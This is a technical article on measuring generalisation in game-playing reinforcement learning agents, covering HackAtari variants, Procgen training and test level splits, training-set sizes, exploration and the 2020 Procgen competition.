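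A few agents scored higher on the altered games, but the same edit can lower another agent's score. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

### Easier for people but not always for agents

A variant that is easier for people can be difficult for a learning program. *HackAtari* helps to check this by also training new PPO agents on the variants. These agents trained for only 10 million frames, and the human scores come from a small study with at least three players per game.

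| Variant | PPO trained and tested on original | PPO trained on original, tested on variant | PPO trained and tested on variant | People, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
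| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

The Pong result is strong evidence that PPO failed to transfer what it learned. PPO learned the variant slightly better than the original game, so the 28.6-point drop can't come from the variant being harder to learn. The same reasoning applies to Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, and almost as well to Freeway.

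In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, even agents trained on the variant scored nothing. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points. Removing the monkeys removes those points, and an agent that starts with random moves may never reach the top and discover the reward for the rescue. When the agent began some episodes on a higher floor, it did learn to reach the baby.

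The original Kangaroo agents had learned to do what earned the most points, which isn't what the manual describes. Their score of zero is evidence of a mismatch between the points and the intended goal, rather than of a misleading cue like the one in Pong. Removing the enemies from Seaquest creates a similar problem, because agents usually earn points by shooting them.

### How much the human comparison can show

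Blüml and colleagues compare agents and people by how much their scores change, after subtracting the score of random play. Let $M$ be a player's score and $R$ the random score, each measured on the original game and on the variant:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN's margin over random play fell from 39.6 points to 5.6 (−86%), while people's margin rose from 5.4 points to 8.4 (+55%).

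These percentages don't show how badly people played. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and people lost by about 12 points on average even in the easier version. DQN lost by 15, which is within the 95% confidence interval for people (−17 to −6). In Space Invaders, DQN's score fell by nine tenths but was still higher than people's. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions, yet the formula gives them an improvement of about 53%.

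The agents also had much less room to improve. DQN was already winning Pong by 19 points out of a possible 21, after training for the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play. The people had played for less than half an hour and were probably still learning. They all played the original game first, so some of their improvement on the variant may come from practice. Asking a second group to play the original game in both sessions would show how much practice alone helps.

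People also had knowledge that the agents lacked. They know that a parked car is harmless, and at least some of them may have known what to expect, since a sample information page for Freeway includes the sentence "All cars are stopped."

The test depends on the variants being no harder for people, and the human results are good evidence that most of them aren't. The results are weaker evidence about how people and agents would compare after similar amounts of practice. The paper's title says that agents are "not even close to human intelligence", but a footnote limits "intelligence" to adapting to this kind of simplification.

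### Shortcuts and unfamiliar screens

An edited game can produce situations that the original never would. In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost always near the height of the ball. If an edit makes the paddle stand still, the agent sees familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. The agent might then fail because it was relying on the opponent's paddle, or because its network responds unpredictably to any unusual picture.

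For SCoBots, the decision tree shows which distances the agent uses, but the evidence for agents that learn from the picture is less direct. A more specific test would move the opponent's paddle to a false height and check whether the agent's paddle follows it. If it did, the agent would be using the opponent's paddle as a guide. If the agent moved erratically, the strange picture would be the more likely cause.

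Some agents that could see the opponent still coped with the variant. Two PPO agents whose images showed only the objects, without the background, scored 18 and 19 in normal Pong and 12 in the variant. They had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the simpler images may not be the only reason they coped.

It is also debatable whether the shortcut is a mistake. In the original game, following the opponent and following the ball lead to almost the same moves and earn almost the same reward. The agent was never rewarded for ignoring the opponent, so training did not favour following the ball. The training method found a policy with a high return, which is what it was meant to do. CoinRun creates a similar ambiguity by always putting the coin at the end of the level.

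The test is still useful to anyone who wants the policy to work against a different opponent. The remedy is to make the shortcut fail in some training episodes, for instance by freezing the opponent. The variant would then no longer be a zero-shot test, so the evaluator would need other changes to the game to find out whether the agent had learned to follow the ball.

### How the choice of edits affects the result

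Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well. The results therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are across the whole suite.

Small details of an edit can greatly change an agent's score. HackAtari has two versions of Freeway in which the cars are stopped, but in different places. With the cars at the edge, PPO made 39 crossings and a relative of DQN called MDQN made 40, both more than in the original game. With the cars in the positions from the human study, PPO made about 8 and MDQN almost none. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 11 crossings in the edge version and 35 in the other. This may be because some policies wait for a nearby car to pass, even when it never moves.

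A newer study with some of the same authors reaches a very different conclusion about agents that learn from pixels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained five types of agent for 40 million frames and tested them on HackAtari variants of 10 games. They also tested the agents with the whole image shifted slightly on the screen.

| Agent | Drop on HackAtari variants | Drop when the picture shifts |
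|---|---|---|
| PPO, learning from pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, object positions on the screen | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, object positions relative to the player | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, object positions on the screen | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, object positions relative to the player | 4% | about 1% |

A transformer is a type of neural network that can relate each object to all the others. Moving everything on the screen together doesn't change positions relative to the player, so it should hardly affect agents that use those positions.

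PPO's 7% drop is far smaller than its losses in the 2025 study. The two studies used different sets of games and different amounts of training, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. The average also leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it can hide a complete collapse in a few games. The same PPO agents that seemed robust on the HackAtari variants lost almost all their performance when the picture shifted.

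Evaluators can avoid favouring one conclusion by choosing the edits before they see any agent's score, either at random or by using every combination of a few settings. For example, *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on the original Breakout and tests them on all 25 combinations of five bat colours and five brick colours, with 30 episodes for each. Some variants should also stay unpublished, because Blüml and colleagues expect that agents may overfit to the suite's particular changes as it becomes popular.

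## Splitting generated levels into training and test sets

People had to design each HackAtari variant, so only a few hundred exist. A level generator can produce billions of levels, so an evaluator need never run out of new ones for testing. The difficulty is ensuring that the test levels are new to the agent but come from the same source as the training levels.

### How a seed becomes a level

In Procgen's Maze, the player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. The software produces a level as follows:

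1. It picks a seed from the set that the researcher has allowed.
2. It uses the seed to start a pseudo-random number generator, which supplies the numbers for every later choice. The same seed therefore always gives the same level.
3. It chooses the size of the maze, from 3×3 to 25×25, with each size equally likely.
4. It lays out the maze with Kruskal's algorithm. At first, walls separate every cell from its neighbours. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if there is no route yet between the cells on either side.
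5. It places the cheese and chooses the artwork.

For example, a 4×4 grid of cells has 24 inner walls. The algorithm removes 15 of them, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so the mouse can always reach the cheese.

The platform game Climber needs another method, because the player could not climb most random arrangements of platforms. Its generator adds platforms one at a time, each within reach of the ones before. It places collectible stars and flying monsters near each platform with fixed probabilities, but leaves out any monster that would make the level impossible. The last platform always has a star.

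Cobbe and colleagues describe what the generator controls in each of the 16 games:

| What the generator mainly does | Games |
|---|---|
| Builds a maze with Kruskal's algorithm | Maze, Heist, Chaser |
| Grows caves or open terrain with cellular automata | CaveFlyer, Jumper |
| Adds platforms or barriers in sequence | CoinRun, Climber, Ninja, FruitBot |
| Divides the space into rooms | Dodgeball |
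| Scatters boulders, diamonds and an exit | Miner |
| Sets when, where or in what form moving objects appear | StarPilot, BigFish, Leaper, Plunder |
| Sets the boss's health and attacks, and the number of rounds | Bossfight |

(A cellular automaton in this context starts with a random grid of rock and open space, then repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours until caves form.)

A new level of Maze requires a new route, while a new level of BigFish mostly changes when and where fish arrive. A generalisation gap in Maze may therefore reflect a different weakness from an equal gap in BigFish. The artwork and backgrounds also vary in every game, though some games have many more of them.

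All 16 games give the agent a 64×64-pixel colour image and accept the same 15 actions, so researchers can use one network design for the whole suite. Many of the actions duplicate others. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* compared their effects in eight games and found between 4 distinct actions in FruitBot and 11 in StarPilot.

### Why an agent can memorise a training level

Nothing in a level is random once it has started. Even the enemy movements in Chaser, which seem unpredictable, depend on the level's seed. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* tested this by copying 400 game states in each of its eight games and repeating actions from them. The same action from the same state always had the same outcome.

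Every solvable training level has a fixed list of moves that completes it. Each episode starts on a randomly chosen level, so no single list works for the whole training set, but an agent could recognise the level from its first frame and repeat the moves that worked before. In a common set-up with 200 levels and 25 million training steps, an agent gets plenty of practice, with an average of 125,000 steps on each level.

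Cobbe and colleagues also tried a set-up closer to an Atari game, with the levels always in the same order. The agent began every episode on the first level and moved to the next whenever it finished one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers tested it with the levels in a shuffled order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

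### The standard protocols

Cobbe and colleagues recommend two ways of testing generalisation:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Average steps per training level | 125,000 | 400,000 |
| Computing time per game | about 3 GPU-hours | about 24 GPU-hours |
| Test levels | full easy range | full hard range |

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* chose 500 training levels after training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Repeating that experiment for every new method would have taken too much computation, so the paper uses a single size near the point where agents begin to generalise. Nearly every method would do badly on the test with far fewer levels, while far more would close the gap between training and test scores even for ordinary methods. The paper describes its training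 length of 200 million steps as an arbitrary figure taken from Atari research.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced a way of choosing which training levels an agent should revisit, uses the same 500 levels and 200 million steps for the hard setting. *Impoola* (2025), which changes how the network summarises pictures, uses 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, so its agents see twice as many levels but get a quarter as much practice on each. Either change could make its hard scores differ from those of an earlier paper, even if the methods were equally good.

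Procgen has a separate protocol for sample efficiency, meaning how quickly an agent learns. In that protocol, agents train and test on the full range of levels.

### The settings that make the split

Three settings determine which levels an environment can produce. `start_level` is the lowest seed, `num_levels` is the number of seeds, and `distribution_mode` chooses between easy and hard (12 of the 16 games have other modes too). A researcher creates one environment for training and another for the test:

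| Setting | Training | Test on the full range | Test on a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `distribution_mode` | easy | easy | easy |
| `start_level` | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| `num_levels` | 200 | 0 (unlimited) | 100 |

Two default settings can spoil the split without raising an error. `num_levels` defaults to 0, which gives the agent unlimited training levels unless the researcher changes it. The generalisation gap will then be close to zero whatever the agent's method, because it had more levels to learn from. `distribution_mode` defaults to hard. If the researcher sets it to easy for training but forgets to do so for testing, the test levels will be harder and the gap will look too large.

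Other settings can replace the artwork with plain rectangles or turn off the backgrounds. These should also match in the training and test environments, unless the researcher wants to test a change of appearance.

EnvPool's *Procgen*, a faster version of the suite, includes the difficulty in the environment's name, as in `MazeEasy-v0`, which makes a mismatch easier to spot. Eight games also have an exploration mode, which replaces the chosen seeds with one difficult level. This mode can't measure generalisation to new levels, even if the researcher sets `num_levels` to 200.

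A public competition in 2020 avoided some of these mistakes by having the organisers choose the settings instead of the participants. In the forum thread *Selecting seeds during training*, an organiser said that the second round would limit every training environment to 200 levels. The organisers also listed the settings they would impose for the test, including easy levels and an unlimited number of seeds.

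### When training levels get into the test

Cobbe and colleagues describe their test set as "held out levels", but also as the full range of levels, which includes the training levels. A competitor asked about this in the thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, and the reply was that each game has $2^{32}$ levels, so repeats are unlikely. The chance that a test episode uses one of 200 training levels is less than one in ten million.

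Overlap matters much more when the test set is small. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the test episodes use training levels. Let $J_{train}$ be the agent's average return on the training levels and $J_{new}$ its average return on new ones. The measured gap is then

$$J_{train} - \big[(1-q)J_{new} + qJ_{train}\big] = (1-q)(J_{train} - J_{new})$$

If an agent trains on levels 0 to 199 and is tested on levels 0 to 999, it has already seen a fifth of the test levels, so $q = 0.2$. An agent that averages 10 points on training levels and 5 on new ones will average 6 on this test, and the measured gap between its training and test scores will be 4 instead of 5.

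Some researchers explicitly exclude the training levels from the test set. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both train on 200 easy levels and test on all the others. One way to attempt this is to set `start_level` to 200 and leave `num_levels` at 0.

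Procgen officially defines `start_level` as the lowest seed the environment will use, but its C++ code appears to ignore this setting when `num_levels` is 0 and to draw from every seed, including the training seeds 0 to 199. The test set would then not be strictly separate from the training set, though this would hardly affect the scores because the chance of drawing a training level is so small.

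To check whether an installed version ignores `start_level` when `num_levels=0`, one can start two environments with that setting and the same random seed, using `start_level=0` in one and `start_level=1000000` in the other. If they show the same levels, `start_level` has no effect. Setting `num_levels` to a positive value avoids the problem. For example, `start_level=200` and `num_levels=1000000` give a test set of a million levels that excludes the first 200.

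Other papers report scores on the training levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels and evaluates them on the same 200. The paper states this clearly and is mainly about how well agents learn, but readers could easily mistake its "evaluation return" for a score on new levels.

### When the test levels change from one evaluation to the next

Procgen chooses different levels each time it runs unless the researcher sets the environment's random seed, which is separate from the seeds that determine each level's contents. Without a fixed random seed, two evaluations of the same policy can give different scores, and one policy can outscore another because it happened to get easier levels.

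*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* compared two network designs on new levels of Heist, a game where the player collects keys to reach a gem, using three different draws of test levels. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so whether the difference counted as significant depended on which test levels were drawn.

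The paper's remedy was to make three draws with fixed random seeds, use the same draws for every policy, and average the results. Each draw had 128 episodes on levels from a set of 100. If the levels were chosen at random, about 72 of the 100 would appear at least once in a draw.

Playing every test level once avoids even this variation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* tests its agent once on every training level, and the agent always takes its most probable action. In a deterministic game, such an agent would get the same score on a level every time, so one episode per level is enough, while an agent that samples its actions needs several.

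A fixed set of 100 levels is a small sample of the game. In Heist, an agent scores 10 points for success and nothing for failure. If it can solve 30% of all levels, its average score on 100 random levels has a standard error of $10\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 0.46 points. With 2,500 different levels, the standard error falls to 0.09. Extra levels require only more computing time, so there is little reason to keep the test set small.

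### Tuning on the test levels

As with game modes, a researcher who chooses settings by their test scores needs new levels to measure the final score. *Prioritized Level Replay* compared versions of its method by their average return on test levels across all 16 games. The method also helped at other values of its two main settings, though by a smaller amount, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

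A level generator can easily produce new test levels. A researcher could train on levels 0 to 199, tune on levels 1,000 to 1,999, and use levels 10,000 to 19,999 only for the final score. Tuning would still adapt the method's settings to these 16 games, so a good final score wouldn't show that those settings suit other games.

### Mixing easy and hard levels

Easy and hard levels can have very different scoring ranges. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that nearly perfect play in StarPilot earns about 64 points on easy levels and 35 on hard ones. A 10% improvement therefore adds 6.4 points on easy levels and 3.5 on hard ones, so a simple average gives more weight to the easy levels.

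*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* uses 200 levels, half easy and half hard, and its main score is the plain average over all of them. It also defines a separate average for each half, which is easier to interpret. For a generalisation test, the training and test sets would need the same mix of easy and hard levels. Otherwise the gap between training and test scores would partly measure the difference in difficulty.

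### Levels that nobody can finish

Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, but do not guarantee it. In Miner, a diamond or the exit is occasionally out of reach. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies on the first step. The developers have left these faults in place to keep new results comparable with old ones.

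A more common fault affects about 7% of Jumper's levels, where the player starts on top of an enemy or the goal and the episode ends after one step whatever the agent does. If the player starts on an enemy in more than a seventh of these levels, more than 1% of Jumper's levels are unsolvable, which contradicts the general estimate.

Such levels affect every agent about equally over a large test set, but in a small one their number can vary by chance. A training set of 200 Jumper levels would have 14 of these instant endings on average, but 10 or 18 would not be unusual. Part of a small generalisation gap could therefore come from one set having more bad levels than the other. Evaluators can check for this by counting the episodes that end after a single step.

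### Other games with generated levels

Obstacle Tower, released in 2019, is a three-dimensional game that tests vision, movement and planning as the agent climbs a tower. Each seed generates a different tower. The game's designers proposed a weaker test on towers from new seeds, and a stronger one on new towers that also have a visual style absent from training.

The NetHack Learning Environment normally generates a new dungeon for every episode, so a researcher who wants a small training set has to restrict the seeds. NetHack creates deeper levels only when the player reaches them, so if fights and level generation draw on the same stream of random numbers, an extra fight can change the next level. A code change by StephenOman (2025) added a separate seed for the layout. The software switches to a second number generator whenever it builds a level, then switches back. Researchers can now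 train an agent on a fixed set of layouts while fights remain random, so the agent cannot rely on a fixed list of moves.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MiniHack, which uses NetHack's engine to build smaller tasks. The researcher writes a short description of a level and leaves some details to chance. In one example, the software chooses lava, water or ice, draws two rivers of it, adds two monsters, and turns 5% of the floor into trees. Researchers can test agents on held-out seeds or on levels generated from a different description. Writing a different description also lets them change one factor at a time.

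**Craftax** is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It usually generates a new world for each episode in both training and evaluation. Agents therefore train on nearly the full range of worlds, so the evaluation is a weak test of generalisation.

Procgen is still in regular use in 2026, although its original code last changed in January 2024, according to the software tracker ecosyste.ms. That code supports Python only up to version 3.10, but EnvPool maintains its own version of Procgen, and PyTorch's reinforcement learning library can also run the games. EnvPool supports Craftax as well. The NetHack Learning Environment, which MiniHack depends on, was still gaining features in 2025. Obstacle Tower shows little sign of recent use.

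## How many training levels agents need

Procgen's standard training sets of 200 and 500 levels are deliberately small, so most agents overfit to them. In experiments that varied the number of training levels, agents needed about 4,000 to 64,000 levels, depending on the game and the network, to play new levels almost as well as familiar ones.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, hitting an obstacle ends the episode and only reaching the coin earns a reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it completes.

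*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, an average of about 2.6 million steps per level with 100 levels and 16,000 with 16,000 levels. The agents with an unlimited supply saw about two million levels, nearly all of them only once. The researchers ran the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes.

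They compared two networks: the small three-layer one that DQN used for Atari, and a deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels completed:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
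| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The paper describes the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The IMPALA network needed far fewer levels. Its gap with 4,000 levels was 1.8 points, about the same as the small network's with 16,000. With 2,000 levels, it did slightly better on new levels than the small network did with an unlimited supply.

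With 100 training levels, however, the two networks were equally bad at new levels. A better network helped only when the training set was varied enough for it to learn general rules.

A success rate of 67% is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent trained without seeing the screen completes about half the levels in Procgen's slightly different version of CoinRun.

### Other games need different numbers

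The same paper tested the IMPALA network, with added memory, on two more games. In RandomMazes, the agent must find its way through a maze while seeing only the 9×9 patch of cells around it. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones. The gap fell below two percentage points only with 64,000 mazes, 16 times as many levels as the IMPALA network needed in CoinRun.

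The paper suggests that memory may be part of the reason, because the agent has to remember where it has been and its type of memory network may generalise poorly. The experiment didn't compare different kinds of memory to test this.

In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent searches a large level for several coins while avoiding monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. After two billion steps, the average scores were:

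| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Training on 6,400 levels almost closed the generalisation gap, but the agents were still far from playing well. Getting a good score took more levels than closing the gap. An agent with unlimited levels reached about 20 points after about six billion steps.

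### Why training scores can rise with more levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games. They used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels, with 200 million steps for each agent. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In supervised learning, a program usually does worse on its training data as the data set grows, because there is more to fit. The small network in CoinRun mostly followed this pattern. In many Procgen games, however, the training score rose again once the number of training levels passed a certain point. The same happened in CoinRun-Platforms, where the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 and then rose to 16.0.

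Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels vary widely in difficulty, so an agent can learn to jump over an obstacle in an easy level and use the same skill in a harder one. This works only if the agent generalises between its own training levels. A large training set probably encourages this, because the agent sees each level too rarely to memorise it.

A large set of training levels can act as a curriculum, because some levels are easy enough for an agent to complete by accident and learn from. An agent trained on a single difficult level has no easier levels to learn from. On the levels in Procgen's exploration mode, random play almost never earns a reward, and PPO still had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps. The researchers chose these levels for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how agents would do on a typical single level.

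### A long sequence can contain few useful levels

An agent may practise on far fewer levels than a game contains. This probably helps explain why agents learned so little in the previous section's fixed-sequence experiment, where every episode began on the first level.

Suppose an agent plays levels in order until it fails one, and completes each with probability 0.8. It reaches the tenth level in $0.8^9$, or 13%, of its episodes, and the twentieth in $0.8^{19}$, or 1.4%. Most of its practice is on the first few levels, however long the sequence is. Many video games order their levels this way, so an evaluator should count how often the agent starts each level during training.

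### When more levels are not enough

An agent that scores well on its training levels but badly on new ones probably needs more training levels or a method that overfits less. If it scores badly on both, it hasn't learned the game properly, and more levels may not help. Cobbe and colleagues found small gaps between low training and test scores in some games after training on 500 levels.

Network size is one possible cause. Cobbe and colleagues compared the small Atari network with the IMPALA network at one, two and four times its standard number of channels (the features each layer computes). Quadrupling the channels gives the network about 16 times as many adjustable weights. The larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small Atari network almost completely failed to train. The small network had scored 90% in the original CoinRun, so its success in one fairly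 simple game did not predict its performance across the suite.

A larger network doesn't help every training method. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) introduced VSOP, a method that learns only from actions that turned out better than expected. Under the easy protocol, it beat PPO on new levels in eight games, matched it in five and did worse in three. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) then gave VSOP eight frames at a time instead of one, and a network that looks for patterns across them. Scores on new levels improved, and improved again with more frames and channels. The same changes did not help PPO in this way, and made it worse in some games.

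### How exploration affects play on new levels

An agent that has found a good route through a training level has little reason to explore the rest of it. A new level may then put the agent in the kind of situation it never practised. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this in a 5×5 grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner, with the goal at the other end of the same edge. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

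One agent usually took the action it valued most and occasionally a random one. The other also favoured actions it had rarely tried. In state $s$, it chose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried that action there, $t$ is the total number of steps so far, and $c$ controls how strongly it explores. Both agents quickly learned the best route in training. From the new corner, the second agent reliably found the best route as well, while the first often did not. Neither used a neural network, so the difference came entirely from the experience they had collected.

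Both agents could have visited the test corner during training, but a Procgen agent can't walk from a training level into a new one. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) tested both situations in a small world of four connected rooms. Its agents trained from 40 starting states, with random exploration fading out after anywhere from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. More exploration hardly changed the training score, but it improved play both from new positions in familiar layouts and in layouts the agents could not have reached in training.

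A second study, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), suggests why exploration can help in unreachable places. It used a cross-shaped world with a goal in the middle and four training tasks, each with its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the agent could work out which way to move from the colour alone. An agent that practised only those routes could learn "on this colour, go down" and then fail on a new colour. An agent that also practised from other positions had to move in different directions on the same colour, so it could no longer rely on colour to choose a direction.

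Explore-Go begins each episode with pure exploration, and the main agent then learns from wherever that ends. It worked well in the cross-shaped world but had mixed results on Procgen. On new levels, it showed no clear difference from PPO in 11 games, and appeared to do better in three (BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot) and slightly worse in two (Chaser and Ninja). In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that stays still ends up in varied situations. The separate exploring agent may therefore not have explored very well. The exploration steps also counted towards the training budget, although the main agent learned nothing from them.

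Jiang and colleagues had more success with EDE, which trains several predictors of future reward and explores where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that the agent lacks experience there. It is designed to ignore uncertainty that more experience cannot remove. On easy Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the DQN variant it builds on. But QR-DQN was a weak starting point, and EDE's mean score was only about level with that of IDAAC, a strong method based on PPO.

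### Agents that stop learning

Adding levels during training can work less well than starting with all of them. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in ten rounds, with all levels drawn from the same generator. In one version of the experiment, each round replaced the previous 100 levels with 100 new ones. In another, each round added 100 levels, so the last round had 1,000.

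In CoinRun, agents that kept their network from round to round did worse than agents that started each round with new random weights, despite far more training by the end. Juliani and Ash call this plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. It differs from overfitting because it also lowers the score on the levels the agent is currently training on. They found the same pattern in a small grid world, and their remedies ranked in a similar order in two other Procgen games, Jumper and FruitBot.

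Agents with larger weights, and with more units that had stopped responding, tended to have lost more of their ability to learn. One effective remedy moves every weight $x$ a tiny distance towards a new random starting value $x_{init}$ after each update:

$$x_{new} = (1-\beta)x + \beta x_{init}, \qquad \beta = 10^{-6}$$

This is weaker evidence about the standard Procgen protocol, which uses the same 200 levels throughout training. When Juliani and Ash trained for longer on a fixed set of levels, performance did not collapse.

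PPO can also stall because its updates are too large. It repeatedly collects a batch of experience and uses it to update the policy. Each batch is only a sample, so the best change for that batch isn't exactly the best change overall. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, show that if the policy changes too much in response to each batch, it keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. When they made the updates smaller after an agent had stalled, the agent immediately began to improve again, so its network had not lost its ability to learn.

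Beukman and colleagues trained agents in Kinetix to solve physics puzzles from a generator. With the default settings, the agents stopped improving before ten billion steps, even though the generator kept supplying new puzzles. With more than a million copies of the game running in parallel, 512 times the default, they kept improving up to a trillion steps. Running more copies makes each batch larger and more representative, and the policy changes less for each step of experience.

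This shows that an agent can stall even with practically unlimited levels. However, Beukman and colleagues didn't test Procgen, and their analysis covers only games with frequent rewards, so it may not apply to games like Maze, where the only reward comes at the end.

### The 2020 competition

The 2020 Procgen competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested many methods under the same limits. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and submitted 4,805 entries. Teams handed in their training code, and the organisers ran it. The final used Procgen's 16 games and four new ones that the teams never had access to, which made it harder to tune a method to particular games.

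Each of the ten finalists competed in two tracks: a generalisation track with 200 training levels per game, and another with no limit on levels. In both, an agent could train for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget for easy levels, and for at most two hours on one graphics processor. The organisers then tested it on 1,000 random levels per game.

To average over games with different scoring, the organisers rescaled each return $R$:

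$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

For the original games, $R_{min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{max}$ is roughly the best achievable score. Some of the results were:

| Team | Unlimited levels | 200 levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner of both tracks) | 0.768 | 0.608 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 0.529 | 0.141 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 0.445 | 0.290 |
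| three_thirds | 0.692 | 0.369 | 0.322 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.370 | 0.200 | 0.169 |

The winning method did much better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels. At this short training length, improving the method mattered more than adding levels. But learning quickly from unlimited levels did not guarantee good generalisation from 200. Joao Schapke, for example, came second in one track and eighth in the other. The gap between a team's scores in the two tracks is only a rough measure of how much the 200-level limit hurt its method, because teams could enter different code in each track. Each final score was also the best of three attempts, so all of them are slightly inflated.

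TRI used phasic policy gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates learning to act from learning to predict the return. It also randomly shifted the training images and penalised the agent for doing nothing. MSRL came second in the generalisation track with ordinary PPO, a wider and deeper network, a penalty on large weights and carefully tuned settings. Its score of 0.529 was more than twice the baseline's, so a weak PPO score may partly reflect poor settings.

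Another entrant, ttom, improved PPO by widening the network and averaging its final image features across the image. *Impoola* later focused on this kind of averaging. Adding a reward for visiting unfamiliar states hardly changed ttom's results, which is further evidence that extra exploration doesn't always help. The two-hour limit may also have disadvantaged methods that need more computation.

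### How far recent agents are from the ceiling

The best Procgen score for 2025 or 2026 is hard to identify because researchers use different games, training lengths and scoring scales. *Impoola* rescales its scores so that 1 means perfect play, and its hard track differs from the original protocol. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* uses the standard 200 easy levels, but covers eight games and trains PPO for only 8 million steps.

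That last study gives a recent measure of how an ordinary method does on a small budget. The table compares its average scores on new levels with the limits that Cobbe and colleagues set for each game. The last column applies the competition's formula:

| Game | Trained without seeing the screen | PPO on new levels, 2026 | Near-perfect play | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 22.9 | 32.4 | 0.72 |
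| Miner | 1.5 | 5.9 | 13 | 0.39 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 18.4 | 64 | 0.26 |
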